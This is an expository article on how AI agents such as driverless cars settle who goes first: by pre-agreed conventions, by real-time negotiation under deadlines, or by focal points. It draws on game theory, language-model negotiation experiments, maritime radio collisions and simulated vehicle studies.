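# Pre-agreed conventions and real-time negotiation among AI agents under time pressure

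## Coordination problems, conventions and negotiation

When two driverless cars from different makers reach opposite ends of a one-lane tunnel at the same moment, one must wait for the other. Either car can go first, but problems arise if both enter or both wait. This is a coordination problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A coordination problem has several workable joint outcomes, and each agent's best action depends on what the others do. An agent here is any system that selects its own actions, such as a car's driving software, an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer or a program that runs on a language model.

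The two cars can settle which goes first by a pre-agreed convention or by real-time negotiation. A pre-agreed convention is a rule set before the cars meet, whether by law, design, training or written agreement. In real-time negotiation, the cars exchange proposals at the tunnel until they agree. Human drivers mix the two and add glances and hand signals.

Driverless cars already run into this problem. In October 2026, bystanders in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo, an Amazon Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab stuck facing one another on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room, and that repeated attempts failed to clear the street. Cars of different brands could not communicate with one another. Herger (2026) adds in *First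 Robotaxi Triell* that developers had trained such cars to cope with erratic human drivers, but robotaxis are erratic in different ways. A single video can't show how often this happens, but more such encounters are likely with three fleets in Austin.

### The tunnel game

Suppose a car gets 4 points for passing first, 3 for passing second, 1 if both wait and −20 if both go. Each cell of the table lists the eastbound car's payoff first.

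| | Westbound car goes | Westbound car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Eastbound car goes** | −20, −20 | 4, 3 |
| **Eastbound car waits** | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The tunnel game has two equilibria in which neither car chooses at random. In one, the eastbound car goes and the westbound car waits. The eastbound car's payoff would drop from 4 to 1 if it waited instead, and the westbound car's would drop from 3 to −20 if it went. In the other, the cars swap roles and payoffs. Nothing in the payoffs favours one equilibrium over the other, so two perfectly competent programs could each work out both and still be unable to tell which one the other car will act on.

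There is a third equilibrium, the only one that treats the two cars alike. In it each car goes with some probability *p* and waits otherwise. For a car to be willing to randomise, going and waiting must be worth the same to it:

- going yields −20*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 24*p*
- waiting yields 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Going and waiting have the same expected payoff when each car goes with probability *p* = 3/26, or about 11.5%. Each car's expected payoff is then 1 + 6/26, or about 1.23 points. Both cars wait in (23/26)², or 78%, of meetings, exactly one goes in 20%, and they collide in 1.3%.

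Trying again after a stalemate is only a partial solution. If the cars repeated the same draw until one moved, they would need between four and five rounds on average, and about 6% of encounters would end in a crash. (A full analysis of the repeated game would let *p* change as well.) A worse crash also makes stalemates more common. If the payoff for a crash were −200 instead of −20, *p* would fall to 1.5% and both cars would wait in 97% of meetings. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) gives the general formula for games of this form, *p* = (*d* − *c*)/((*d* − *c*) + (*b* − *a*)), where *a* is the payoff when both go, *b* the payoff for waiting while the other goes, *c* the payoff when both wait and *d* the payoff for going while the other waits.

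If a rule lets the eastbound car go first, that car gets 4 and the westbound car gets 3. A car that arrives equally often from each side then averages 3.5, nearly three times the 1.23 it could expect without the rule. Even a car that was always westbound would do far better with the rule, since it would get 3 every time.

### Why such a rule enforces itself

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of rules like this one in the book *Convention* (1969). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in how the members of a population act in a recurring situation is a convention if five things hold:

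1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants it followed by all, as long as at least all but one follow it.
5. Some rival regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, would have the same kind of support if at least all but one followed that instead.

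These five facts must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

"Eastbound first" fits the definition well. A westbound car that expects eastbound traffic to go gets 3 by waiting and −20 by going. An eastbound car that expects the other to wait gets 4 by going and 1 by waiting. Each does best by following the rule because it expects the other to, so no enforcement is needed. The fourth condition is stronger than a Nash equilibrium because it also concerns what each car would prefer the other to do. Neither car would benefit if the other broke the rule, since even the yielding car gets 3 if the other goes and only 1 if it doesn't. The rule is arbitrary, as the fifth condition requires, because "westbound first" would have worked equally well. The third condition fits only loosely, since both cars rank a crash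 last and a stalemate next to last but disagree about which of them should get the extra point.

Critics have attacked nearly every part of this definition, and two of the objections matter for machines. The economist Robert Sugden pointed to conventions that solve no coordination problem, such as those in the game of Chicken (also called Hawk-Dove). In Chicken, a player who yields does better if the other yields too, and so would like the other to break the rule. The tunnel would become a game of Chicken if the payoff for both cars waiting were 3.5 instead of 1. A rule about who goes first would still be an equilibrium, but it would no longer meet Lewis's fourth condition. Whether a priority rule counts as a convention in Lewis's sense therefore depends on how bad a stalemate is.

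The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that Lewis's definition leaves out the "ought" that conventions carry. Lewis answered that conventions tend to become norms, because anyone who breaks one acts against both their own preferences and other people's, and others respond with reproach or distrust. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not a necessary connection. This matters in practice for driverless cars, because there may be nobody to reproach a car that breaks a convention, and the same cars may not meet again, so distrust would have no effect. The payoffs of the interaction itself would then be the only incentive to comply, unless regulators or manufacturers add penalties.

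Common knowledge is also a demanding requirement. Even if both makers happen to have programmed "eastbound first", each car needs grounds to predict that the other will apply the rule. Without those grounds, a cautious program may stop at the entrance anyway.

### Traffic lights and correlated equilibrium

A traffic light settles the order in a different way. It shows green to one car and red to the other, and who gets the green can change from one meeting to the next. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, supplied the theory behind this. In a correlated equilibrium, as Forges and Ray explain it, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can raise its expected payoff by disobeying while the others obey. Written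 out for player *i*, for each recommended action *a*ᵢ and each alternative *b*ᵢ:

Σ *p*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ *p*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)

Here *a*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions, *p* for the probability of each combination of actions, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff. The sum covers everything the others might do.

At the tunnel, a light that picks each order half the time passes this test. When one car has a green light, the other has a red. The car with the green gets 4 by going and 1 by waiting, while the car with the red gets 3 by waiting and −20 by going. Both cars average 3.5 points if they follow the light, so neither has a standing advantage. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Correlated Equilibrium*, describe the traffic light as a fair randomising device and list fairness and the complete avoidance of crashes among its benefits.

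A traffic light can be worth following even if it is defective. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes a light where a driver who sees green knows only the probability that the cross traffic has a red. In the tunnel game, following a green light makes sense if that probability is at least 23/26, or about 88%. If a crash has a payoff of −200, the threshold rises to 98.5%, so drivers facing severe accidents need a very reliable light.

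People do not always follow such signals. In an experiment by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich that Forges and Ray review, participants in a game of Chicken followed about 75% of recommendations from a device that was a correlated equilibrium, and 53% from one that was not. Other experiments in the same review found that people obey less as the two sides' payoffs grow more unequal. They also found that more people coordinate when the signal names an action outright than when it is a code, especially if they meet new partners each round. Software will obey whatever signals its designers choose, so the compliance rates are of little use for predicting how cars will behave. The finding about codes is more relevant, because programs from two companies can also interpret the same message differently.

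### How much the agents' interests conflict

The tunnel combines a large common interest with a small conflict, which is sometimes called impure coordination. In a pure coordination problem there is no conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and do not mind which of two restaurants they go to. Its example of impure coordination is a telephone call that has been cut off. Each person would rather the other paid to call back, but each would rather pay than not talk, and if both call they get a busy signal. The equivalent of a busy signal in the tunnel is much worse.

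In the restaurant case, the two people can coordinate on any option that stands out to both, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. If they can talk, neither has a reason to mislead the other. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested language models that could not communicate with each other, both in games of this kind and in one where interests partly conflicted. At the tunnel, where interests conflict, each car gains a point if it can persuade the other to yield, so a message such as "I am going first" may be sincere, a bluff, or a commitment that the sender cannot take back. If both cars send this message and follow through, they crash.

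### Copies and strangers

Many AI agents learn by self-play, in which a program trains with copies of itself. This hides the coordination problem, because the copies can all settle on the same arbitrary habit. Cross-play tests agents by pairing them with agents from other training runs or other builders. Suppose one company's cars have learned "eastbound first" and another's "westbound first". Each fleet averages 3.5 points in self-play. When the two fleets meet, in half the encounters each car has priority under its own rule, so both go and get −20. In the other half, both wait and get 1. The average is −9.5, much worse than having no rule.

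*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports such a gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. One training method scored 23.97 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play, even though the same method produced every agent. Hu and colleagues use "zero-shot coordination" to mean coordinating with a partner at the first meeting, without prior contact. They give driverless cars from several firms as an example of where it will be needed.

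Agents can fail to coordinate even when they all run the same maker's software. Miami New Times described a 21-second video of two Waymos in an apparent standoff at an intersection in Miami Beach. The cause is unclear, but a standoff is possible in principle because identical programs in identical positions will pick the same action unless their rule includes a tie-break.

### From fixed rules to open bargaining

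Conventions and negotiation are the ends of a range. At one end is the fixed rule, which needs no messages. It is often a right-of-way rule, which assigns priority by a feature both agents can observe, such as direction of travel. In the middle are rules that rely on a short signal, such as a traffic light, a siren, or a single "I yield" whose meaning the designers settled beforehand. At the other end is open bargaining, in which agents exchange offers and counteroffers and may raise reasons that no rule-maker thought of. Whichever method the agents use, a careful designer also provides a fallback, the action an agent takes when the rule or negotiation fails.

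Bargaining can do better than a fixed rule by using information that the rule leaves out. Suppose one car is carrying a patient, so that passing first is worth 10 points to it instead of 4, with all other payoffs unchanged. The cars' combined payoff is 13 points if the patient goes first and 7 if the patient goes second, so a rule that does not depend on who has the patient yields 10 on average. Successful talks would yield 13. If failed talks leave both cars waiting, bargaining beats the rule as long as it fails less than about 27% of the time. If failed talks end in a crash, the limit is just under 6%. In the original game, either order is worth 7 points in total, so talks can only move one point from one car to the other, and any failure lowers the total.

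A siren would also get the patient through first, without any bargaining, provided that only cars with patients use it. But any car can gain a point by pretending to carry a patient, whether it uses a siren or negotiates.

Anyone who sets up a convention for AI agents therefore has to work out how to choose it, how to verify that the agents follow it, and how to protect it against defectors, which are agents that depart from it through a fault, through ignorance or for gain. "Eastbound first" and "westbound first" do equally well at the tunnel, but a real rule also has to cover cases its designers did not foresee and may have to last as fleets change. Verification matters because a mismatch can be worse than no rule. As for defectors, a car that always goes will average −8 points against partners that insist on their turn, because half of the meetings end in a crash, but it will get 4 points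 every time against partners whose fallback is to brake.

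## What deadlines do to negotiation

Two cars negotiating over which enters a tunnel first have to finish early enough to act on the result before they reach it. This deadline limits how many offers they can exchange. It also makes their fallback important, because they can't negotiate again if time runs out before they agree.

### How many offers fit

A simple formula gives the time budget:

number of exchanges = (time to conflict − time to manoeuvre) ÷ time per exchange

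An exchange is one offer and the answer to it, and an incomplete exchange is useless. Suppose each car is 10 seconds from the tunnel and must start braking 4 seconds before the entrance to stop in time. The cars then have 6 seconds to negotiate.

Many language models are too slow to negotiate under tight deadlines. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports that its bargaining assistant took an average of 10.55 seconds to respond when using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was rejected because it took more than 40 seconds. A car at the tunnel using either model would have to brake before making its first offer.

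Small specialised models can be much faster. In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) built simulated cars that negotiate in English. A large model needed about 10 seconds for each decision, while a small model trained to imitate it needed between 0.14 and 0.2 seconds in the scenarios that called for negotiation. At 0.2 seconds per message, a two-message exchange takes 0.4 seconds, so 15 exchanges fit into the 6 seconds, ignoring transmission delays.

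Ships have far more time. Two ships 5 nautical miles apart, heading straight at each other at 15 knots each, will meet in 10 minutes. If they need 4 minutes to turn clear and each radio exchange takes 30 seconds, they have time for 12 exchanges.

### When negotiation is worth the risk

Let *C* be the value of following the convention, *N* the value of a deal tailored to the occasion, *D* the value of failed talks, and *q* the chance of agreeing in time. Negotiation is then worth *qN* + (1 − *q*)*D* on average. It beats the convention if this is more than *C*, which rearranges to:

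*q* > (*C* − *D*) / (*N* − *D*)

In the tunnel game, the convention gives each car an average of 3.5 points. Suppose a tailored deal is worth 3.9, and that cars whose talks fail go back to choosing at random, which is worth 1.23. Negotiation then beats the convention only if *q*, the chance of agreement, is above 2.27/2.67, or 85%. The threshold is high because a deal would gain each car 0.4 points over the convention, while failed talks would lose it 2.27. If the tailored deal were worth 5 points, a 60% chance of agreement would be enough. If it were worth 3.9 but failed talks always ended in a crash, the chance of agreement would have to be above 98%.

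The time budget matters because *q* usually rises with the number of exchanges. If each exchange has an independent 30% chance of producing a deal, the chance of a deal is 83% after five exchanges and 88% after six. The cars therefore need six exchanges to pass the 85% threshold, so with 6 seconds available, each exchange can take at most one second.

### Keeping the convention as the fallback

If the cars instead follow the convention whenever talks fail, *D* equals *C* and the threshold falls to zero. The expected value of negotiating becomes *C* + *q*(*N* − *C*), which is never less than *C* as long as the cars only accept deals that improve on the convention. Talks that finish in time and have no drawbacks of their own therefore don't make the expected outcome worse, and they improve it whenever there is a chance of a deal.

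Real negotiations may not meet those conditions. Computing offers could slow a car's reaction to a pedestrian. Lost messages are a more basic problem. If one car believes they have a deal and the other believes the negotiation has failed, they will act on different rules. A fixed cut-off time doesn't fully solve this, because an acceptance sent just before the cut-off can arrive after it. One remedy is to let cars use messages to give up priority but never to claim it. If an "I yield" message is then lost, both cars wait, which delays them but doesn't cause a crash.

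Using the convention as a fallback also strengthens the bargaining position of whichever car has priority. Suppose again that one car is carrying a patient and that going first is worth 10 points to it, but that it is westbound and eastbound traffic has priority. If the cars swapped order, the westbound car would gain 7 points and the eastbound car would lose 1, so a self-interested eastbound car would demand at least 1 point to agree. The westbound car could give up as many as 7 and be no worse off than under the rule. But if the cars have no way to transfer points, the convention can block a swap that would have helped the patient greatly. If the fallback were instead for both cars to wait, at 1 point each, the eastbound car would gain from yielding even without compensation.

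### Language models against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) measured how often language models agree before a deadline. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate. They bargained over seven issues, including salary, holidays and location, and each agent had a private table of points for every option. Their interests conflicted on some issues, while other issues allowed trades that benefited both. The agents took turns sending a message and a proposed contract, and either could accept the latest proposal or leave for an outside offer worth 4,500 points.

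Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. The software deducted time for each message as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. In one condition, the agents were told the time limit once, at the start. In the other, they also saw the seconds remaining at every turn. Each condition had 100 negotiations per time limit.

With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, agents told the time limit only once closed 12 of 300 deals, while agents given a countdown closed 97 of 300. Even with the full 360 seconds, the countdown only raised the success rate from 11% to 56%. In both conditions, the last offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, more than twice the 9,000 they could get from their outside offers. But the countdown made agents more willing to accept, multiplying the odds of acceptance by 6.4 after adjusting for the time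 limit and the value of the offer.

When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, pairs of agents using the same model agreed in 98–100% of negotiations, and the few failures came from an agent choosing its outside offer. Pairs with a time limit and no countdown had averaged 6.7 messages, which gave them room for about as many offers, so a shortage of offers can't explain their failures. But a turn limit also removes the need to weigh long messages against the time they take, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the agents' ability to track time.

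More pairs agreed when every turn included a reminder to act urgently because the deadline was approaching than when they saw the exact number of seconds left. This suggests that the agents had trouble acting on the deadline as well as knowing the time. The artificial speaking delay doesn't explain the countdown's effect, because without the delay and with a 30-second limit, the countdown still raised agreement from 1% to 84%. With 120 seconds or more, every pair agreed with or without the countdown.

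Results varied widely among the ten model configurations that Sehgal and colleagues tried. Averaged over the three time limits, GPT-4.1, which does no separate reasoning before it answers, reached agreement most often, in 45% of negotiations without a countdown and 72% with one. GPT-5 reasoned at such length that it managed only about 2.5 messages per negotiation and averaged 3% agreement even with a countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged less than 4% at every reasoning setting. The small model Qwen3-8B averaged about 31% with reasoning switched off but no more than 3% with it on. The countdown had a statistically significant effect in five of the ten configurations. Only GPT-4.1 with a countdown and at least 300 seconds would have passed the 85% threshold from the tunnel example, although a seven-issue contract is much harder to settle than who goes first.

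In May 2026 the researchers tested two other ways of presenting the deadline. One repeated the total time limit at every turn, and the other told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before acting. Each row of the table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, with each figure based on 300 negotiations. Figures can be compared only within a row, because the services that run the models had changed since the original experiment.

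| Added to each turn | Model | Limit stated once | With the addition | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of total time | GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| Reminder of total time | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| Reminder of total time | GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| Instruction to track time | GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| Instruction to track time | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
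| Instruction to track time | GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

A prompt to track time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than a real countdown did, but slightly hurt GPT-5-mini. A designer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works for one agent's model will work for another's.

In bargaining experiments published in 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found that people's agreements cluster just before time runs out, a pattern known as the deadline effect. One explanation is strategic. Whoever makes the last possible offer forces the other side to accept it or get nothing, so both sides have a reason to wait. People also tend to concede more as a deadline approaches, which the agents without a countdown mostly didn't do. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much better people would have done. Copying the human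 habit of waiting would be risky at the tunnel, because cars that agree at the last moment have no time left to discover a misunderstanding.

### Newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2025. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well newer models control how long they work, though not in negotiation. Agents were given 222 tasks and asked to work for set periods, from one minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, compared with 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

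Overruns were most common when the requested time was short. On each task's shortest requested time, Fable overran 79% of the time, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. On one question with a limit of 75 seconds, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes. On the longest requested times, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of the requested period. GPT-6 Astra's overruns were much smaller, but most of them also came on the shortest requested times. The shortest requested times were all at least a minute, so the results are not direct evidence about encounters that last a few seconds.

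The agents could consult a clock, and they relied on such outside information to judge time. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues from the record and asked agents how long a finished task had taken, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. Garikaparthi's *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that language models have this difficulty because nothing in tokens, the fragments of text they read and write, directly measures elapsed time.

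*Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a benchmark called Gaia2, in which models set to reason harder did worse on time-sensitive tasks. Training may reduce the problem. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes a method that trains agents in games that keep moving while they reason, gives them updates during that reasoning, and gradually increases the time pressure. For an encounter at the tunnel, though, an ordinary timer that stops the talks and triggers the fallback would be simpler than teaching a model to sense time.

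### Ships that bargain by radio

Ships' officers have minutes to negotiate and are well aware of the time, yet their talks can still end in collisions. International collision regulations specify how ships should pass each other, but officers sometimes use VHF radio, the standard short-range voice radio at sea, to agree on something else. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency discourages this in *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), a guidance note for seafarers. It warns that officers may be talking to the wrong ship, may misunderstand each other, and may waste time on the radio that they should spend following the regulations. The note quotes a judge who in 1995 called attempts to agree on a passing manoeuvre by radio "fraught with the danger of misunderstanding" and found that a radio conversation had probably contributed to a collision, if only by distracting the officers from their radar.

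Three later collisions show different ways for such talks to fail:

- **A wrong word.** In a case published in 2002, two ships were approaching each other in fog. One called for a "red to red" pass, meaning left side to left side, after the colour of the light that ships carry on that side. The other acknowledged. But the caller had poor English and meant "green to green", right side to right side. Neither crew properly checked what the other ship was doing.
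- **The wrong ship.** In a case published in 2006, an officer agreed to pass right side to right side with someone aboard a third ship, not the one approaching. The deal also required a turn that broke the regulations. The two ships turned towards each other and noticed too late.
- **A deal against the rules.** In 2014, a bulk carrier and a container ship collided in open sea with little traffic around. Their officers had relied entirely on the radio to negotiate a manoeuvre that broke the regulations. They didn't speak English, the working language of both ships, so an officer who took over the watch on one of them couldn't follow what they had agreed.

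The 2006 case is the most useful for designing AI agents. The officer was talking to the wrong ship, but according to the agency, the ships would still have passed safely if the deal had followed the regulations. A ship that never heard of a deal will probably follow the convention, so a deal that the right ship hasn't understood does little harm if it matches the convention but is dangerous if it departs from it.

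Better identification solves only part of the problem. Most commercial ships now broadcast their name and position through an automatic identification system (AIS), but the agency still advises against negotiating by radio. *Misuse of VHF radio communications and the COLREGS*, published by the confidential incident-reporting programme CHIRP, recommends that neither ship rely on an agreed manoeuvre until its crew can see the other ship carrying it out. CHIRP is also concerned that routine bargaining makes officers less confident in the regulations and hesitant to apply them.

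These cases don't show how often radio talks fail, because investigators study collisions and there are few records of successful conversations. The agency itself accepts that officers may sometimes need the radio, for example in waters where a local pilot guides the ship.

United States law is more favourable to negotiation than the international regulations. Sean Tortora, a master mariner who teaches at the US Merchant Marine Academy, compares the two in Professional Mariner's *VHF use under COLREGS*. The US Inland Rules, which apply on the country's inland waters, contain nearly the same passing rules but add the words "unless otherwise agreed", and they let ships agree by radio. This resembles the design in which agents negotiate first and fall back on a convention if they don't reach an agreement.

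Having both systems also creates a problem. In the Ambrose Channel, the approach to New York, the boundary between them runs through buoys 5 and 6. Ships that meet a little further out, at buoys 1 and 2, are under the international regulations, and Tortora considers even an agreement to pass on the normal side a violation of them. He argues that American mariners confuse the two systems because their wording is similar. AI agents would need to know both the local rule and whether they may negotiate exceptions to it.

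### Negotiation between simulated cars

Software could avoid some of the officers' mistakes. Cars can digitally sign their messages to prove which car sent them, and can use fixed terms that make clear which side is meant. But those terms are themselves a pre-agreed convention, and experiments by Cui and colleagues suggest that such a convention matters a great deal.

The cars began with no shared strategy, and talking had mixed effects. When the cars had to leave a highway, 33% of silent cars collided, compared with 53% of those that could talk. When merging onto a highway, silent cars always collided and talking cars did so 67% of the time. The agents were then allowed to debrief after failed runs and agree on a convention for negotiating the next encounter. Collisions fell to 18% when leaving the highway and 7% when merging. The agents had trouble understanding one another's elaborate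 messages and eventually settled on short signals such as "hold" and "go".

*CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for negotiation. Each simulated car has a fast planner that keeps driving while a slower language model negotiates with other cars, so slow negotiation doesn't leave the car without instructions. An evaluator checks each round for agreement, safety and efficiency, and passes its criticisms to the next round. The study used 92 tests with two to eight cars to compare this system with cars that followed traffic rules.

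| Situation | Rule-following cars | Negotiating cars |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 72% | 72% |
| Merging | 90% | 92% |
| Lane changes | 25% | 50% |
| All tests | 72% | 80% |

The percentages are the share of tests that the cars completed with a perfect score. Negotiation did not improve this measure at intersections, where traffic rules give clear instructions. It helped most with lane changes, where the rule-following cars did badly. A better set of rules might have narrowed the gap. The overall difference is about eight tests.

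Computing delays lowered the negotiating cars' driving score by a modest 6.62% in the merging tests. Unrestricted talk did much more harm. Without the evaluator and the method for choosing which cars should talk to each other, the cars kept stopping and completed only about 10% of their routes. All the negotiating cars ran the same system, so the results don't show how well cars from different makers would negotiate.

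### The case against fixed protocols

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Collaboration Gap* that AI agents will have to rely on improvised communication, because nobody can write a protocol in advance for every situation that agents will meet in the open world. Even if someone did, they argue, nobody could enforce it on agents with different owners.

The researchers gave pairs of language models a maze on a six-by-six grid to test how well agents improvise. Each agent saw a copy with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but they could communicate however they liked. Pairs that reached the goal scored 1, and others received partial credit for getting closer. The researchers tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves.

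Nearly all the models did worse with a partner than alone, even when the single agent also had to combine two partial maps. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 with a copy of itself, but GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 even though it could solve such mazes on its own. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row then column, and the second read them in the opposite order. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order, so the early messages didn't reveal the mix-up.

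The opening message had a large effect. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. O3 tended to open by defining a coordinate system, listing what it could see and asking for the missing squares. If the weaker model began with a vague message, o3 partly copied its style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker agents that then finished the maze on their own, but bringing o3 in later helped less.

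These results support the argument less than they first seem to. The agents were free to improvise, but most did it poorly. Their scores improved when one of them quickly established a convention for describing the maze. A shared vocabulary doesn't have to anticipate every situation in which agents will use it. If the designers had fixed the coordinate system beforehand, the agents could have skipped that step and still negotiated the route.

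A convention for urgent encounters only needs to cover the conflicts that recur and provide a cautious fallback for the rest, such as slowing down and stopping. This will sometimes waste time, and stopping isn't always safe, but real-time negotiation also needs a fallback because it too can leave conflicts unresolved.

Conventions can be hard to enforce because no authority controls every AI agent, and an owner may gain by ignoring a protocol. But in a coordination problem, each agent already has a reason to follow the convention if it expects the others to, and governments can set rules for cars and ships regardless of who owns them. Negotiated deals are no easier to enforce, since an agent that would break a public rule for gain could also break a promise it made three seconds earlier, and its partner would have less time to find out.

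The maze experiment also had no time limit. Agents could take up to 50 turns, which would last almost nine minutes at the 10.55 seconds per message measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Davidson and colleagues' case is stronger when agents have that much time and the work is hard to predict. Their example is two coding agents that can each see only part of a project and must agree on folder structures, package versions and shared dependencies. A rule about which agent goes first would settle very little of that, and a misunderstanding would usually lead to some rework rather than a collision.

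## Agreeing without talking by choosing what stands out

Two agents with no rule to follow and no time to talk can still coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. In an informal survey in the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Many chose the clock at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). Any other place would work just as well if both people went there, but they can coordinate on the clock because each can expect the other to think of it.

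At the tunnel, each car might expect the eastbound one to go first, or the larger one, or the one that arrived earlier. This only helps if both cars' programs pick the same feature.

### How often people agree

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, set the pattern for experiments on focal points. One group of people answered simple questions however they liked, while another tried to give the same answer as an unseen partner. Shared tastes would affect both groups, so if the second group agrees more often, its members must be thinking about one another. Mehta and colleagues distinguished three reasons for agreement. An option may come to mind first (primary salience), a person may expect it to come to other people's minds first (secondary salience), or a rule for choosing may single it out, as with the Eiffel Tower for a meeting in Paris (Schelling salience).

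The usual measure of agreement is the coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random have chosen the same option. With *n* players, of whom *m*ⱼ choose option *j*:

coordination index = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose ten players split 7, 2 and 1 over three options. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one player and then another. The two players match if they chose the same option, which happens in 7 × 6 = 42 draws from the group of seven, 2 from the group of two and none from the lone player. The index is therefore 44/90, or 0.49. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 1.47. This is about 1 for random choice, however many options there are, and equals the number of options, here 3, for full agreement.

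Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, repeated the 1994 design with 301 people in the United States and 12 new questions, which asked for things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Two people gave the same answer 14% of the time when any valid answer would do. When they could earn a bonus by matching, this rose to 31%, so more than two thirds of pairs still failed. With the bonus, the number of different answers in a group of 50 fell from about 32 to 11.

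### Why people converge

Level-k reasoning explains focal points as a chain of predictions. A level-0 player chooses by instinct, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level below. If the players only need to match and instinct favours heads over tails, every level chooses heads.

The same chain works badly at the tunnel. Suppose a level-0 car goes because going first has the best payoff. A level-1 car expects this and waits, and a level-2 car expects the other to wait and goes. Two level-1 cars would therefore both wait, and two level-2 cars would both go and crash. The cars never consider "eastbound first", because the payoffs already determine what level 0 does.

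In team reasoning, a theory that the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, each player asks "what should we do?", finds the rule that would serve both best if both followed it, and does its own part. A westbound car that reasons this way would accept "eastbound first" as long as no other rule stood out as much. The two cars together get 7 points under this rule and about 2.5 if they choose at random as in the mixed equilibrium.

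The theories differ most when the players want slightly different outcomes. Schelling tried a version of heads or tails in which heads paid one player more and tails paid the other more. Sixteen of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other still chose heads. If these players had been paired at random, 58% of pairs would have made the same choice, not much better than the 50% expected from tossing coins.

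Later experiments gave less support to focal points. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) describes a game in which two players each chose which of two Chicago skyscrapers to go to. People often coordinated on a well-known label when the payoffs were equal, but did so much less often when the payoffs differed even slightly. In the most extreme cases, a 2% difference reduced coordination below the rate expected from random choice. The paper explains this with a level-k model in which players use labels only to break ties between equal payoffs.

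Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people coordinate on the salient label more often, but only when both players had the same payoffs. When the payoffs differed, the stakes had no effect, and coordination stayed close to what the level-k model and the mixed equilibrium predict. People may therefore reason as a team when their interests coincide and as individuals when they conflict. This is discouraging for the tunnel, where the first car gets a third more than the second.

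### Acting on the deal they would have made

Virtual bargaining, a third account, connects focal points with negotiation. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, describe it as imagining a negotiation and then acting on the likely result. If the parties would clearly have agreed on one plan, they can act on it without negotiating. An ambulance and an empty taxi at the tunnel might coordinate this way without a siren if each driver could see what the other was driving.

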